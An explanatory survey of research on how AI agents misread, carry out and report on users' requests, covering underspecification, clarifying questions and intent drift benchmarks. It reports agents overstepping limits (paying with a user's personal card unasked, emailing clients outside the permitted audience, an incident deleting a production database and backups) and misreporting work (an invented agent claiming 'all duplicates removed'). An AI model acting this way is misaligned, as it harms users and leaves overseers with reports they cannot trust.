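# Tracking the gap between what a user asked, what an AI agent understood and what it delivered

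## The request, the interpretation and the result

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task in many steps, using tools such as files, browsers or payment accounts. People give agents jobs such as cleaning up a spreadsheet, booking a flight or repairing a program, and often see only their own instruction and the agent's final message. In between, the job passes through several versions, and its content can change from one to the next. Psychologists, interface designers and people who test AI models have worked on this problem under different names, so it helps to define some terms first.

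### Five versions and four gaps

A job starts with an *underlying intent*, which is what the user wants, whether or not they have said it. The user puts part of that intent into a *request*, the words the agent receives, including later corrections. The agent then forms an *interpretation*, which is what it takes the request to require. The *result* is what the agent then changes, makes or does in the world. Finally, the agent gives a *report*, its own account of its work, which is usually its closing message.

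Neighbouring versions can differ at four points. The expression gap occurs between intent and request when the user leaves something out, picks an ambiguous word or gets a fact wrong. The interpretation gap occurs when the agent reads the request differently from how the user meant it. The execution gap occurs between interpretation and result when the agent fails to carry out the request as it understood it. The reporting gap occurs when what the agent tells the user about the result differs from the result itself.

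The overall gap is not always the sum of these gaps, because an agent can close an expression gap by correctly guessing what the user forgot to mention. A literal reading would have carried that gap through to the result. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) points out that most benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) rest on an "oracle communication assumption", under which the user's messages always convey the intent accurately and in full. These benchmarks therefore leave out the expression gap, and an agent can score well on them without having to notice that a request is incomplete.

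The interpretation is the hardest version to observe, because an observer has to infer it from what the agent writes and does, and the two can disagree. *CAVEAT* (2026), a study of shopping agents, gave agents two equally weighted preferences, such as a lighter laptop and a longer battery life, and varied only the order in which the request stated them. Agents bought the inspected product that was best on preference A in 45 of 50 runs when A came first, and the one best on B in 41 of 50 runs when B came first. They often restated the preferences faithfully, then justified the purchase by a priority the user had never expressed. Restating the request correctly is therefore weak evidence that an agent interpreted it correctly.

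### Why acting makes a misreading costly

Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes one as a model that decides for itself how to reach the user's goal and which tools to use. The agent works in a loop, planning, taking a step, checking the result and revising the plan, until the job is finished or it has to consult the user. A chatbot's user sees a misreading before it has any other effect and can quickly ask again, but an agent can act on a misreading before the user sees it, and each pass through the loop builds on the last.

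OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* gives an early hypothetical example in which a user living outside Japan tells an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. If a chatbot had only suggested the ticket, the mistake would have been absurd but harmless.

Long and Chilton (2026), in *SPEAR*, imagine an agent that has to book a conference flight and finds that the company payment account has expired. It pays with the user's saved personal card and reports only that the flight is booked and all is set. The booking is fine, but the agent has treated permission to book as permission to choose who pays, and nothing in its report would alert the user to the change.

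Few agent actions are irreversible in themselves. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls (single uses of a tool) appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the calls, which came from one company's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half were software work. The figure probably understates the risk, because a reversible step can lead to an irreversible one. For example, a row deleted from a mailing list can be restored from a backup, but that won't recall letters already sent from the incorrect list.

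### An invented example: the customer list

In this invented example, a shop has a customer list of 1,000 rows. Before a mailing, a user asks an agent to "remove the duplicate customers". The user wants one letter per household, which means removing 115 rows and keeping 885. Some of the surplus rows are plain repeats. Others list a customer's partner, or a person who signed up twice with different email addresses.

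The agent takes "duplicate" to mean a repeated email address, a defensible reading that covers 46 of the 115 rows. But its comparison is case-sensitive, so it counts an address typed once with a capital letter and once without as two different addresses, and it misses six of the 46 rows. The agent removes 40 rows, leaves 960, and reports "all duplicates removed".

The shop posts 960 letters to 885 households, 75 too many. Of these, 69 (115 minus 46) come from the interpretation, which never covered those rows, and 6 (46 minus 40) come from the execution. If a programmer fixed the capital-letter fault, the agent would fully meet its own target, but the shop would still send 69 surplus letters. The agent is only partly responsible for those 69, since the user could have written "one row per household" and did not.

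The report is false even under the agent's interpretation of the request, because six repeated email addresses are still in the list. The user, who has households in mind, would also have received the same sentence if the agent had done the job correctly.

Voroshilov (2026) sorted errors by cause in a similar way in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, which simulated a Hong Kong asset manager whose agent had to email eligible clients from a database of 415 invented contacts. Before computing any score, he assigned each breach of the rules to one of three causes: contradictory records, unsafe execution of a task the agent had kept within bounds, or a widening of the agent's scope. Fifteen duplicate records with conflicting values led to one to five ineligible recipients in every run, even when the agent behaved correctly. Without the sorting, those errors would have counted against the agent. A real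 customer list would have the same problem, for example where a household's address is spelled in two ways.

### Grounding in conversation

People regularly face the expression and interpretation gaps in conversation and mostly manage them. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) gives the standard account of how they do this. Grounding is the joint process by which speaker and listener come to believe that the listener has understood. In the presentation phase, one person says something, and in the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence of having understood it. The speaker has not asked or told anyone anything until the acceptance phase is complete.

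People in conversation aim to understand each other "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", so the standard rises with the stakes. In British calls to directory enquiries, callers repeated the number back more than 70% of the time, but few people would check gossip that way.

Most speakers look for positive evidence that the listener has understood them, not just an absence of complaint. A nod, an "uh huh" or continued attention can provide it, but speakers usually learn more from a relevant next turn. In a Marx Brothers exchange that Clark and Brennan quote, Groucho tells Chico that he wants him to meet Mr. Jones, and Chico asks where he should meet him. Chico's question immediately reveals the misreading, which takes one more line to repair.

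An agent may do the whole job in its next turn. If the agent in the customer-list example had opened with "Sure, I'll remove the duplicates", it would have acknowledged the request but repeated the one word whose meaning was in doubt. The first evidence of how it understood the request would still have been a file with 960 rows.

Clark and Brennan also explain why users write such loose requests. People try to keep the combined effort of both parties low, and in conversation, saying something rough and letting the listener help fix it often takes less effort than planning a perfect sentence. Fixing a message with the other party's help takes more effort by letter or email, so writers revise before they send. When a user instructs an agent as casually as a colleague across the desk, the effort needed to fix a misunderstanding may be closer to that of a letter than a conversation.

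### The gulfs of execution and evaluation

*Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) describes two gulfs between a person and a computer. The gulf of execution runs from the user's goals to the state of the system, and the user crosses it by translating a goal into operations the machine accepts. The gulf of evaluation runs the other way, and the user crosses it by working out whether the state of the system meets the goal.

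Their example of the second is a water tank. The user wants to control how fast the level rises, but the meter shows only the current level. This provides the necessary information in the wrong terms, so the user has to compare readings over time to work out the rate. Displaying the rate removes that work. In the mailing, "960 rows remain" is like the level meter, and "960 letters for 885 households" would be like the rate display.

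The gulf of execution remains when an agent accepts plain language, but the agent now does the translation, out of the user's sight. Hutchins and his co-authors saw the drawback of conversational interfaces long before language models. Such an interface stands between the user and a hidden world, and the user deals with descriptions of things instead of the things themselves. An agent's report is one of these descriptions.

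The gulf of execution is the user's difficulty in getting a goal across to a machine, which today falls mostly under expression and interpretation. The execution gap, despite its similar name, is the agent's failure to do what it understood the request to mean, as with the six rows.

### Specification, process and evaluation

*Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) adapts the two gulfs to systems that take a description of an outcome instead of a command. In AI research, alignment broadly means getting an AI system to do what people intend. The paper divides it into specification alignment (agreeing on what the AI should do), process alignment (agreeing on how it should do it) and evaluation alignment (helping the user verify and understand the result).

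The paper's running example is the request "Write a TODO app", a program for keeping a to-do list. A coding assistant is working on specification when it answers with a description of the app it will write, in JavaScript and HTML, with items that users can add and delete. It is working on process when it names the libraries and coding style it will use. Running the finished code in an isolated environment, where the user can see whether it works, supports evaluation.

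Terry and his co-authors distinguish interpretation from skill. An image model can make a photorealistic picture that omits details the user asked for, or a poor picture that includes every one of them. The same distinction divides the letters in the customer list example into groups of 69 and 6. The user and the AI can settle the specification before, during or after the work, and settling it afterwards is often efficient if the output is easy to edit. When actions are costly, affect safety or cannot be undone, Terry and his co-authors want the user to be able to check the AI's interpretation first. By that rule, an agent could test its interpretation of "duplicate" on a copy of the list, but should let the user check it before the print run.

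Their three terms do not correspond one to one with the four gaps. Specification alignment covers both expression and interpretation, because it tests whether the user and the AI agree on the outcome, regardless of how they reached that agreement. Process alignment concerns the user's control over the method. A user who had seen that the agent would compare addresses character by character might have caught the six rows in advance. Evaluation alignment can fail even when the result is flawless. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) applies the framework to a model that gives correct answers its users cannot verify. The report needs its own entry because it is often the user's only means of verification.

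### Three meanings of "intent drift"

In the customer-list example, the user's intent stays the same. It may change during a longer job, and the literature uses "intent drift" for at least three different things that can happen when it does.

One is a change in the user's own goal. *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift* (2026), which concerns database queries built up in conversation, gives an exact test for it. Let S_pre be the set of the user's commitments before a message and S_post the set after it. Drift has occurred if and only if S_pre is not a subset of S_post, meaning the user has withdrawn or replaced a commitment. Adding a condition does not count. Zhang, Chao and colleagues call this kind of change intent shifting and include silent shifts, in which the user reconsiders, perhaps because of a question from the agent, without fully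 announcing it.

*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses "intent drift" for a failure that may occur after a user legitimately changes their mind, in which superseded parts of the user's intent still influence the agent's answer or action.

In a third use of the phrase, the goal stays fixed and the work moves away from it. *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* applies it to long dialogues that gradually diverge from the user's intent although each step looks correct. Voroshilov applies it to an agent that widens its scope beyond an authorised purpose. In his test, a simulated manager sent six messages pressing for more recipients, none of which changed the rules. When the agent's instructions included the rules, it contacted people outside the permitted audience in 4 of 15 runs (his abstract gives 2 in 15, which matches a milder version with three messages).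 When the instructions left the rules out, it did so in 13 of 15. The 13 in 15 is a doubtful measure of drift, because the firm's intent was fixed but nobody had told the agent what it was. The failure is therefore at least partly an expression gap.

Related terms add to the confusion. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), *goal drift* means that a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall goal. *CAVEAT* applies the label *objective drift* to the shopping agents that mistook word order for a priority. *Intent Drift in the Age of Agentic AI*, from the IT governance association ISACA, even applies "intent drift" to security controls that have outlived their original purpose.

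The customer list illustrates the three main meanings. In the first, the user changes the goal, for example by deciding halfway through the job that business customers should get one letter for each named contact. In the second, the agent is told about this change but keeps merging the contacts, so it is working towards an outdated goal. In the third, the goal stays the same but the agent departs from it, for example by reformatting untidy phone numbers it comes across. All three fit a broad definition of growing divergence between what the user now wants and what the agent is working towards. The narrower meanings still need separate labels, because limiting which columns the agent may edit would stop the reformatting but not the merging of contacts.

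## How an agent misinterprets a request at the start

A request is underspecified when it leaves open a choice that changes whether the result is right. "Remove the duplicate customers" is underspecified because the user didn't say what counts as a duplicate. The user also didn't name a program for editing the list, but that omission doesn't make the request underspecified, because any program could produce the same rows.

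### Defaults that look like finished work

When a request leaves out a detail, an agent can stop and ask for it, or assume a plausible value and carry on. In an example from *Drift-Bench* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for a count from a database of how many times Brazil scored during "the game", without giving the date. If the database holds several Brazil games, the agent might pick the latest one or add them all up. Either way, it returns a number in a sentence that would read the same if the user had given the date.

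An agent could make its interpretation visible by stating its assumption. *AgentHabit* (2026), which classifies how agents behave on everyday tasks, separates agents that flag the assumptions they proceed with from agents that don't. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) similarly sorts research agents' responses into those that ask, those that state an assumption and those that show no sign of having noticed a gap in the request. An agent that adds "I counted the game on 6 November" to a bare number lets the user correct a wrong guess in one line. Neither scheme can distinguish a silent agent that missed the gap from one that saw it and didn't mention it.

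Silent defaults can be hard for users to spot. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks. One version was complete, and in the other six the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. They tested every pairing of five models with four harnesses (the software that feeds a model its context and runs its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs, and scored completion separately from compliance with the task's restrictions. Unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask. Unclear constraints cut compliance by 73.0 points but completion by only 2.1, so a user who checked only that the work was done would have noticed almost no difference.

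The 73 points show how often an agent's default behavior broke a restriction that the user had in mind but had not clearly stated, not how often agents disobeyed. Huang and colleagues scored every run against the full set of restrictions, including those the agent never received, and had placed tools in each environment that could break them.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, found a similar problem when agents maintain software systems, where a wrong assumption can delete things. They built 69 tasks from documented incidents and tool behaviour and worded each instruction in 32 ways, varying how clearly it stated the action, how uniquely it identified the target ("the old one" might match several) and how far a mistake would spread. They kept the environment and the correct action fixed. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted, depending on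 the agent and model, it changed the wrong object, went further than necessary, or both. Vague targets caused most of the wrong-object errors. Wording that pointed to a shared or live system barely made agents more hesitant.

Most of those 32 wordings are deliberately vague, and Ji and colleagues had switched off the prompts that ask a user to confirm each action, so this failure rate does not represent everyday use. But the pattern also occurs outside the laboratory. Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 incident at PocketOS, where an agent reportedly working on a staging environment (a copy used for testing) deleted the production database and its backups. The instruction had not confined the agent to the staging copy.

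### Four classes of fault

Missing information is one of several faults a request can have. Bao and colleagues sorted these faults into four classes, drawing on theories of communication that include Paul Grice's maxims for cooperative conversation. The classes divide into 11 types, such as false presupposition, insufficient information, indirect intent and several kinds of ambiguity.

| Class | What is wrong | Original request | Faulty version |
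|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | The goal is hard to pick out | How many nations won no silver medals? | The same question, after a remark about how tech stocks are doing |
| Premise | The request assumes something false | A count of certain award-winning films | The same count, limited to a 2025 festival that does not exist |
| Parameter | A needed value is missing or buried in distractions | Brazil's goals in the game on 6 November | Brazil's goals in "the game" |
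| Expression | The wording allows several readings | The notes where the method is "decision" | The notes "when deciding methods" |

The classes need different repairs. A premise fault gives the agent a definite but wrong instruction, so the agent can't find it by looking for missing information and has to compare the request with the data. In the silver-medal example, the agent has everything it needs and only has to ignore the rest. In the customer-list request, the word "duplicate" is an expression fault.

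Bao and colleagues tested seven models on 350 tasks, first with the original instructions and then with faulty ones that the models had no chance to ask about. On operating-system and database tasks, GPT-5.2's score fell from 91.0 to between 46.3 and 57.7, depending on the class of fault. Across the seven models, the average loss was 41% to 50% of the original score. Losses were smaller, at 13% to 34%, on tasks that used outside services through an API (a fixed interface for calling another program), where false premises caused the largest losses.

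Three of the seven models scored higher on the API tasks when the request had an expression fault. Chance may explain some of this, since scores varied a lot between runs, and some of the faults were probably also harmless. One rewrite replaced "month" with "moon cycle", which a language model can easily understand. Zhang and colleagues point out in *Beyond Oracle Communication* that telling a model to write a faulty request does not guarantee that the fault changes the request's meaning. Their own benchmark, Drift-Bench++, keeps the four classes and adds a check that the meaning has changed.

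### Running both versions of an intent

In Drift-Bench++, an intent is a pair, I = (f, C). The frame f identifies the task, such as buying a pair of jeans, and C is the set of conditions the result must meet. Each condition has a slot, an operator and a value, for example price, "at most" and $20.

A fault is then an edit to the conditions. Applying the edit to the true intent I₀ gives I_Q, the intent that the faulty request literally expresses. Software executes both in the test environment and compares the outcomes, Y₀ and Y_Q. Zhang and colleagues keep a faulty request only if the outcomes differ in the way that its type of fault should produce:

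- If the request withholds a condition, Y_Q must contain everything in Y₀ and more. Where the outcome is not a set, it must simply differ.
- If it replaces a value or rests on a false assumption, Y_Q must differ from Y₀.
- If it adds a requirement the user doesn't have, Y_Q must be strictly smaller than Y₀.
- If it is ambiguous, two readings must lead to different outcomes, one of them Y₀.
- If it only adds off-topic talk or puts the request indirectly, the outcomes must be equal.

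Two language models from different families must also recover the same edit from the wording, and a text check confirms that the withheld values are absent. Together, the three steps rejected 31% of the candidates for online shopping and nearly half of those for customer service. Some rejections may only reflect disagreement between the two models, but the rates are high enough to cast doubt on benchmarks that skip such checks.

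In one of the shopping tasks, the user wants wide-leg, regular-fit, tummy-control jeans in black, size 3X-Large, for under $20, and 14 possible purchases qualify. The faulty request replaces the price with "options that fit my budget". An agent that follows this request literally could make any of 25 purchases, 11 of which meet every condition the user wrote down but cost too much.

An agent that chose at random from the 25 would be right 56% of the time. An agent that always took the cheapest would be right every time without learning the budget, because the 11 wrong purchases fail only on price. A default can therefore be good or bad, and the final purchase doesn't show what reasoning produced it. Comparing only the number of purchases in each set can also mislead, because dropping the size condition from the original intent leaves 14 valid purchases too, but different ones.

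On the customer list, the same comparison would isolate the 69 surplus rows that come from the interpretation, because it carries out each interpretation without error. But it works only if the task can be broken down into conditions and a program can decide which outcomes are right. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that highly open-ended tasks often meet neither requirement.

### A simulated user with limited patience

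Zhang and colleagues built 1,780 faulty requests for WebShop, a simulated online store, and 763 for the retail and airline parts of τ²-bench, where an agent changes orders and bookings for a customer. The agent can use its tools freely, ask the simulated user a question or propose a result. A standard user starts with 10 units of patience. A question uses up 2 units and a rejected proposal uses up 4. When too few units remain for another exchange, the agent has to submit its best attempt. After four questions, only 2 units remain, which is too few to cover a rejected proposal.

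The user's intent can also change without the user saying so. Some changes become possible when the user's patience falls to a set level, and others when the agent asks about a detail the user might reconsider. In one run, the agent asked a shopper about hair colour and budget. The question triggered a new requirement for quality materials, but the shopper answered without mentioning it. The software checks each proposal against what the user wants at that moment.

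The simulated users have five personas, based on a psychological scale of decision-making styles. The "avoidant" user declines to answer half of the questions and starts with 8 units of patience, while the "dependent" user gives two details at a time and starts with 12. A program sets what the user wants and may reveal, and a language model only words the user's messages.

The main test used the DeepSeek-V4-Pro model and the "rational" persona, with one fault per request and silent changes switched on. Scores are percentages of the maximum reward.

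| Agent | Shopping | Retail desk | Airline desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot ask the user | 52.5 | 49.9 | 46.6 |
| Asks freely when unsure | 54.8 | 67.6 | 55.3 |
| Best of the 11 methods tested | 58.0 | 71.6 | 59.5 |

Asking questions helped much more at the service desks than in the shop, where one of the published questioning methods scored 45.6, lower than the agent that could not ask. When a request had four faults, the airline score of the agent that could not ask dropped from 46.6 to 6.8, though its retail score barely moved.

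Silent changes of intent accounted for much of the score that agents lost at the retail desk. Without them, the agent that could not ask questions scored 73.4 instead of 49.9, and one of the strongest agents scored 86.4 instead of 71.4. When the agent that could not ask failed after a change that affected the answer, its final submission would have satisfied the user's previous goal in 66% of the cases that could be checked.

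The user's manner also made a large difference. On the same retail tasks, with the same faults, the agent that asked questions freely scored 77.3 with the dependent user and 41.3 with the avoidant one. The personas are stress tests, not estimates of how common such people are, but the 36-point gap suggests that an agent's score with one cooperative simulated user is a poor predictor of how it will cope with an evasive one.

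Zhang and colleagues say even the best agents are far from "oracle performance", meaning what they would achieve with perfect communication. The gap is hard to measure because they do not report scores for the same agents on complete requests with a fixed goal. For the strong agent, the retail results without silent changes account for about 15 points of it. The earlier Drift-Bench does provide a direct comparison, but for older models, which lost nearly half their score on database and operating-system tasks when they could not ask questions.

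### Mismatches on a deployed platform

To see whether real users produce such faults, Zhang and colleagues examined 16,596 sessions collected over ten weeks from an unnamed deployed agent platform. Each session had at least two user messages. Two language models judged whether the later messages repaired, revised or changed the original request. Where the two agreed, 23.7% of sessions showed a mismatch between request and intent, and all four classes of fault occurred. Sessions with a mismatch needed more tool calls and received lower quality scores than matched sessions without one.

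The 23.7% excludes sessions with a single user message and sessions on which the judges disagreed, so it is not a share of all use. It also doesn't measure how often agents misread requests, since a user may send a revising message after an agent exactly follows a faulty request, or after changing their mind.

The method also misses problems the user never notices. If the shop owner accepts the 960-row file, the judges have no correction to find. The true rate of mismatch could therefore be higher or lower. Company policy prevents the release of the sessions, so outside researchers can't check.

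### Why agents guess

*Let Me Clarify* (2026) observes that clarifying behaviour "remains scarce in practice", despite much research on training models to ask. Several explanations exist, some with stronger evidence than others.

Training may lead an agent to guess what a user means instead of asking. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's replies, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If the raters see only the next message, a complete answer may look better than a question, even when the question would have led to a better answer one turn later. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) offers this explanation as speculation. The paper also tests a remedy in which annotators answer the model's question and see its next reply before they choose. Models trained on these judgements answered factual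 questions better than models trained on single-turn preferences, and they could also learn when a question was worth asking.

The experiment shows that preference data can change how a model handles ambiguity, but not that single-turn preferences made today's agents guess. It also tested only factual questions, and the model had no tools and nothing it could delete.

Bao and colleagues partly blame benchmarks, most of which penalise an agent for leaving the direct path. They think this encourages "blind obedience", which is plausible, but they offer no experiment that links scoring rules to what models learn. AM-Bench shows how such a penalty can arise. An agent that stopped to ask got no reply, and the run usually counted as incomplete, although Huang and colleagues accept that stopping can be the right decision.

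There is firmer evidence that the software around the model, called the harness, affects whether an agent asks for clarification or guesses. In AM-Bench, agents' rate of asking varied more between harnesses than between models. Huang and colleagues compared only five models and four harnesses, but their result suggests that part of the guessing comes from how developers set an agent up, and not from training alone.

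Sometimes an agent guesses because it has no way to ask. In one Drift-Bench run, a user asked DeepSeek-V3 to copy a "sensible" value between rows that were "adequately related". The model wrote "This is ambiguous" and then updated the database anyway, treating two rows as related because they showed the same number of games played. Bao and colleagues interpret this as the model putting finishing the task ahead of safety. But the test didn't allow the model to ask questions, so the run is poor evidence of what it would have done if it could. The run does show that an agent can recognise an ambiguity and still act on a guess.

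Guessing may also be the better policy much of the time. Most of the platform sessions on which the judges agreed showed no mismatch. In Drift-Bench++, the agent that could not ask still earned about half the available reward on requests the researchers had deliberately damaged. Even for the agent that asked freely, much of its success came from good guesses. On shopping tasks with hidden information, 62% of its reward came from runs in which it never learned everything the user had left out.

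Questions also take up the user's time. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) scores models on whether they ask useful questions and stop at the right moment. K2-Think V2 succeeded relatively often but had a strongly negative overall score because it took too many turns. GPT 4.1, an older model without a reasoning mode, came close to the best possible score. The designers chose the penalty for each turn, and a different penalty could change the ranking.

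Asking is better than guessing when (1 − p) × L > q, where p is the probability that the guess is right, L is the loss from a wrong guess, and q is the loss from asking a question that settles the matter. With the patience values in Drift-Bench++, q is 2 and L is 4, so an agent should ask when its guess has less than a 50% chance of being right. In the jeans example, a random choice has an expected loss of 0.44 × 4, or 1.76, so guessing is slightly better than asking.

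That result depends on a user who checks every proposal and rejects the wrong ones, but the shop owner finds out about a wrong guess only after the letters have gone. Even if the email reading were right nine times out of ten, guessing would produce an average of about seven surplus letters per mailing, while asking would take one short question.

The rule also assumes that the agent can roughly estimate p. Huang and colleagues estimate, from the questions agents asked in AM-Bench, that full answers would let agents finish much of the unfinished work but would not prevent most of the constraint violations. One likely reason is that a missing restriction, unlike a missing goal, doesn't obstruct the work, so the agent may not notice it. An agent that never considers a second reading of "duplicate" in effect sets p to 1, so it will not ask, however serious a mistake would be.

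## How the interpretation goes out of date during long tasks

An agent's interpretation can be right at the start of a job and wrong by the end. Suppose the agent in the customer-list example was correctly preparing one letter per household, and the owner then asked for separate letters to each business contact. The agent would have to replace that requirement, keep the others, and discard anything it had worked out from the old one, such as an order for 885 envelopes. If the job is long, the software around the agent may shorten the conversation to a summary that leaves out the change. The change may also be lost if the agent passes the printing to a second agent, which works from a paraphrase.

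### Revisions and withdrawals

In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang and colleagues (a different team from the one behind Drift-Bench++) built a benchmark called IntentFlux. Drift-Bench++ includes changes of mind that the user keeps quiet about, but in IntentFlux the user announces every change. The benchmark treats the user's intent as a set of goals, G, and allows three edits:

- Add(g) turns G into G ∪ {g}.
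- Delete(g) turns G into G \ {g}.
- Replace(g, g′) turns G into (G \ {g}) ∪ {g′}.

Each dialogue starts from an existing task with its own grader, such as a programming exercise, a maths problem or a database query. Zhang and colleagues split the task into small goals and add two kinds of information that later go out of date. A *variant* is a value that the user later replaces, such as a different programming language. A *decoy* is a constraint that the user later withdraws. They keep a decoy only if obeying it would change the grader's result. At the end, the simulated user asks for the final answer without summing up what it should contain.

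The easy, medium and hard levels allow up to one, three and five variants per goal, with the same limits on decoys. In a trial on 627 tasks, dialogues averaged 13.2 turns at the easy level and 37.1 at the hard level. In the "clean" condition, the agent receives the final goals directly.

The main measure, the rate of fully correct solutions, is the share of 125 test tasks on which the agent earns full marks for what the user wants at the end. The gap is the clean rate minus the rate in drifting dialogues, for the same model and tasks. The table gives the rates in percent and the gap in percentage points.

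| Model | Clean | Easy | Medium | Hard | Gap, clean to hard (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2 | 34.4 | 24.0 | 18.4 | 40.8 (30.4 to 51.2) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.4 | 36.8 | 37.6 | 20.0 | 38.4 (29.6 to 47.2) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63.2 | 38.4 | 32.0 | 26.4 | 36.8 (28.0 to 45.6) |
| GLM 5.2 | 57.6 | 36.8 | 30.4 | 23.2 | 34.4 (26.4 to 43.2) |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8 | 37.6 | 26.4 | 22.4 | 38.4 (30.4 to 47.2) |
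| HY3 | 59.2 | 32.8 | 30.4 | 20.0 | 39.2 (30.4 to 48.0) |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64.0 | 44.8 | 31.2 | 19.2 | 44.8 (36.0 to 53.6) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 59.2 | 28.8 | 24.0 | 23.2 | 36.0 (28.0 to 44.8) |

Every model produced 58% to 70% fewer fully correct solutions in the hard condition than in the clean one. The intervals overlap too much to rank the models by the size of this drop. The clean rates look low partly because 42 of the 125 tasks require summaries or descriptions of data, where full marks are very hard to get. Gemini 3.5 Flash got full marks on none of these in either condition. It solved 79 of the other 83 tasks when it received the goals directly, and 33 in the hard dialogues.

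An agent can give a wrong answer in a drifting dialogue without having followed an outdated goal. Zhang and colleagues read through failed runs and found that agents often left out what the user had withdrawn. On tasks that required a function call, a common mistake after the user replaced a value was to put the new one in the wrong field. The gap therefore reflects all the difficulty of working out the final intent from a changing conversation, and obeying old instructions is only part of that.

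The effect on scores also depends heavily on the task. In the 627-task trial, which used Gemini 3.5 Flash, the average score on one set of programming problems fell from 0.582 at the easy level to 0.273 at the hard level, while the average on function calls rose slightly, from 0.657 to 0.705.

### Length, gradual disclosure or outdated information

Models may do worse in long conversations whether or not anything changes. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) started this debate by showing that models can lose track of a task when the user reveals it piece by piece, even if everything the user said earlier still holds. Later researchers have therefore tried to separate the effects of extra turns, gradual disclosure and changes of mind.

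Zhang and colleagues ran a control on Qwen3.5-122B to test the effect of conversation length. The user gave all the final goals in the first message, then sent neutral messages confirming that nothing had changed, until the conversation had as many turns as the drifting version. The mean score, which includes partial credit, was 0.734 in this control, compared with 0.778 in a single turn and 0.469 with drift. All three scores come from the same model and the same 125 tasks, but Zhang and colleagues do not state the difficulty level of the drifting dialogues.

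The extra turns therefore explain little of the overall loss, except in maths. The maths score fell from 0.952 in a single turn to 0.667 both in the control and with drift. The extra turns alone could account for that whole loss, apparently because the model committed to an answer too early. On ten short programming exercises, the extra turns did not lower the score, but drift cut it from 1.000 to 0.400.

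The control doesn't test gradual disclosure, because the user gives every goal at the start. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) tested this by taking tasks that normally fit in one message and inventing earlier conversations that ended with the original request. In these conversations, the user could reveal a missing detail, revise a value, or finish one task and switch to a related one that reused some of the same information. The table gives GPT 5.5's accuracy, in percent, when each kind of change happened twice.

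| Conversation | School maths | Database queries | Web search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Two details revealed late | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Two values revised | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Two switches of task | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |

Late details lowered scores most in web search, where an agent may have spent its early effort looking for the wrong thing. Switching tasks lowered scores most in maths and database queries. Revising a value twice lowered scores by at most four points, and the apparent gain in software repair was two tasks out of 50.

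These losses are much smaller than the gaps in IntentFlux, but Tack and colleagues used only two revisions in a short conversation, while the hard IntentFlux dialogues mix several revisions and withdrawals over dozens of turns. When Tack and colleagues increased the number of changes in the maths conversations, accuracy gradually fell for every kind of change, so an agent that handles one correction well may still lose track after many.

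Tack and colleagues tested nine models on a combination of all three changes. Most lost accuracy on most tasks. Three models scored zero on software repair, but at least partly for practical reasons. GPT 5.1, for example, used up its limit of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly looking through files.

### Keeping a list of what still applies

If an agent loses track of changing requirements, one remedy is to keep a current list for it. Zhang and colleagues built a system called StateForge that does this without retraining the agent:

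1. After each user message, a model called the tracker works out which goals the user has added, deleted or replaced, and updates a list of active requirements.
2. The tracker also removes conclusions that depended on a dropped goal. The list keeps what the user stated separate from what the agent inferred, so the tracker can find them.
3. The software inserts the list between the earlier conversation and the newest message, where the agent reads it just before answering.
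4. A second tracker records the required output format, and a final check can send a badly formatted answer back for another attempt.

In the customer-list example, the second step should lead the agent to cancel the order for 885 envelopes when the owner changes the rule for businesses. An agent that updated only the rule could produce the right letters and still order too few envelopes.

Zhang and colleagues tested StateForge with Qwen3.5-122B on the medium dialogues. It raised the mean score from 0.367 to 0.467 and the rate of fully correct solutions from 26.4% to 36.8%. When they gave the agent the true final intent in place of the tracker's estimate, the mean score reached 0.549. (Elsewhere in the paper, the same model has a medium-level mean score of 0.240, identical to its rate of fully correct solutions, so that figure may leave out partial credit.)

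Compressing the conversation without sorting out what still applied had little effect. On the same dialogues, the unaided model scored 0.367, compared with 0.354 for a system that kept a rolling summary and 0.392 for one that compressed the history in two phases. A summary can keep both an old value and its replacement, so the agent still has to work out which one is current.

The single-turn score was 0.778, so the drifting dialogues lowered the unaided agent's score by 0.411. StateForge recovered 0.100 of this loss, and a perfect list of requirements would have recovered another 0.082. The remaining 0.229, more than half of the loss, persisted even when the agent had the correct final requirements. Tack and colleagues found a similar pattern with GPT 5.5 on database queries. Restating the user's true intent at every turn raised its accuracy after task switches from 65% to 75%, still below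 the 80% it reached on a single message.

Knowing what the user now wants is therefore not enough. In both tests the agent still had the old conversation in its context, and the outdated material may have still affected its answers. A user could avoid this by copying the current requirements into a new conversation, which closely resembles the clean condition. But if the agent were halfway through a real job, switching to a new conversation would also remove its record of what it had already done. The main IntentFlux tasks require only a final answer, so the benchmark doesn't measure the effect of losing that record.

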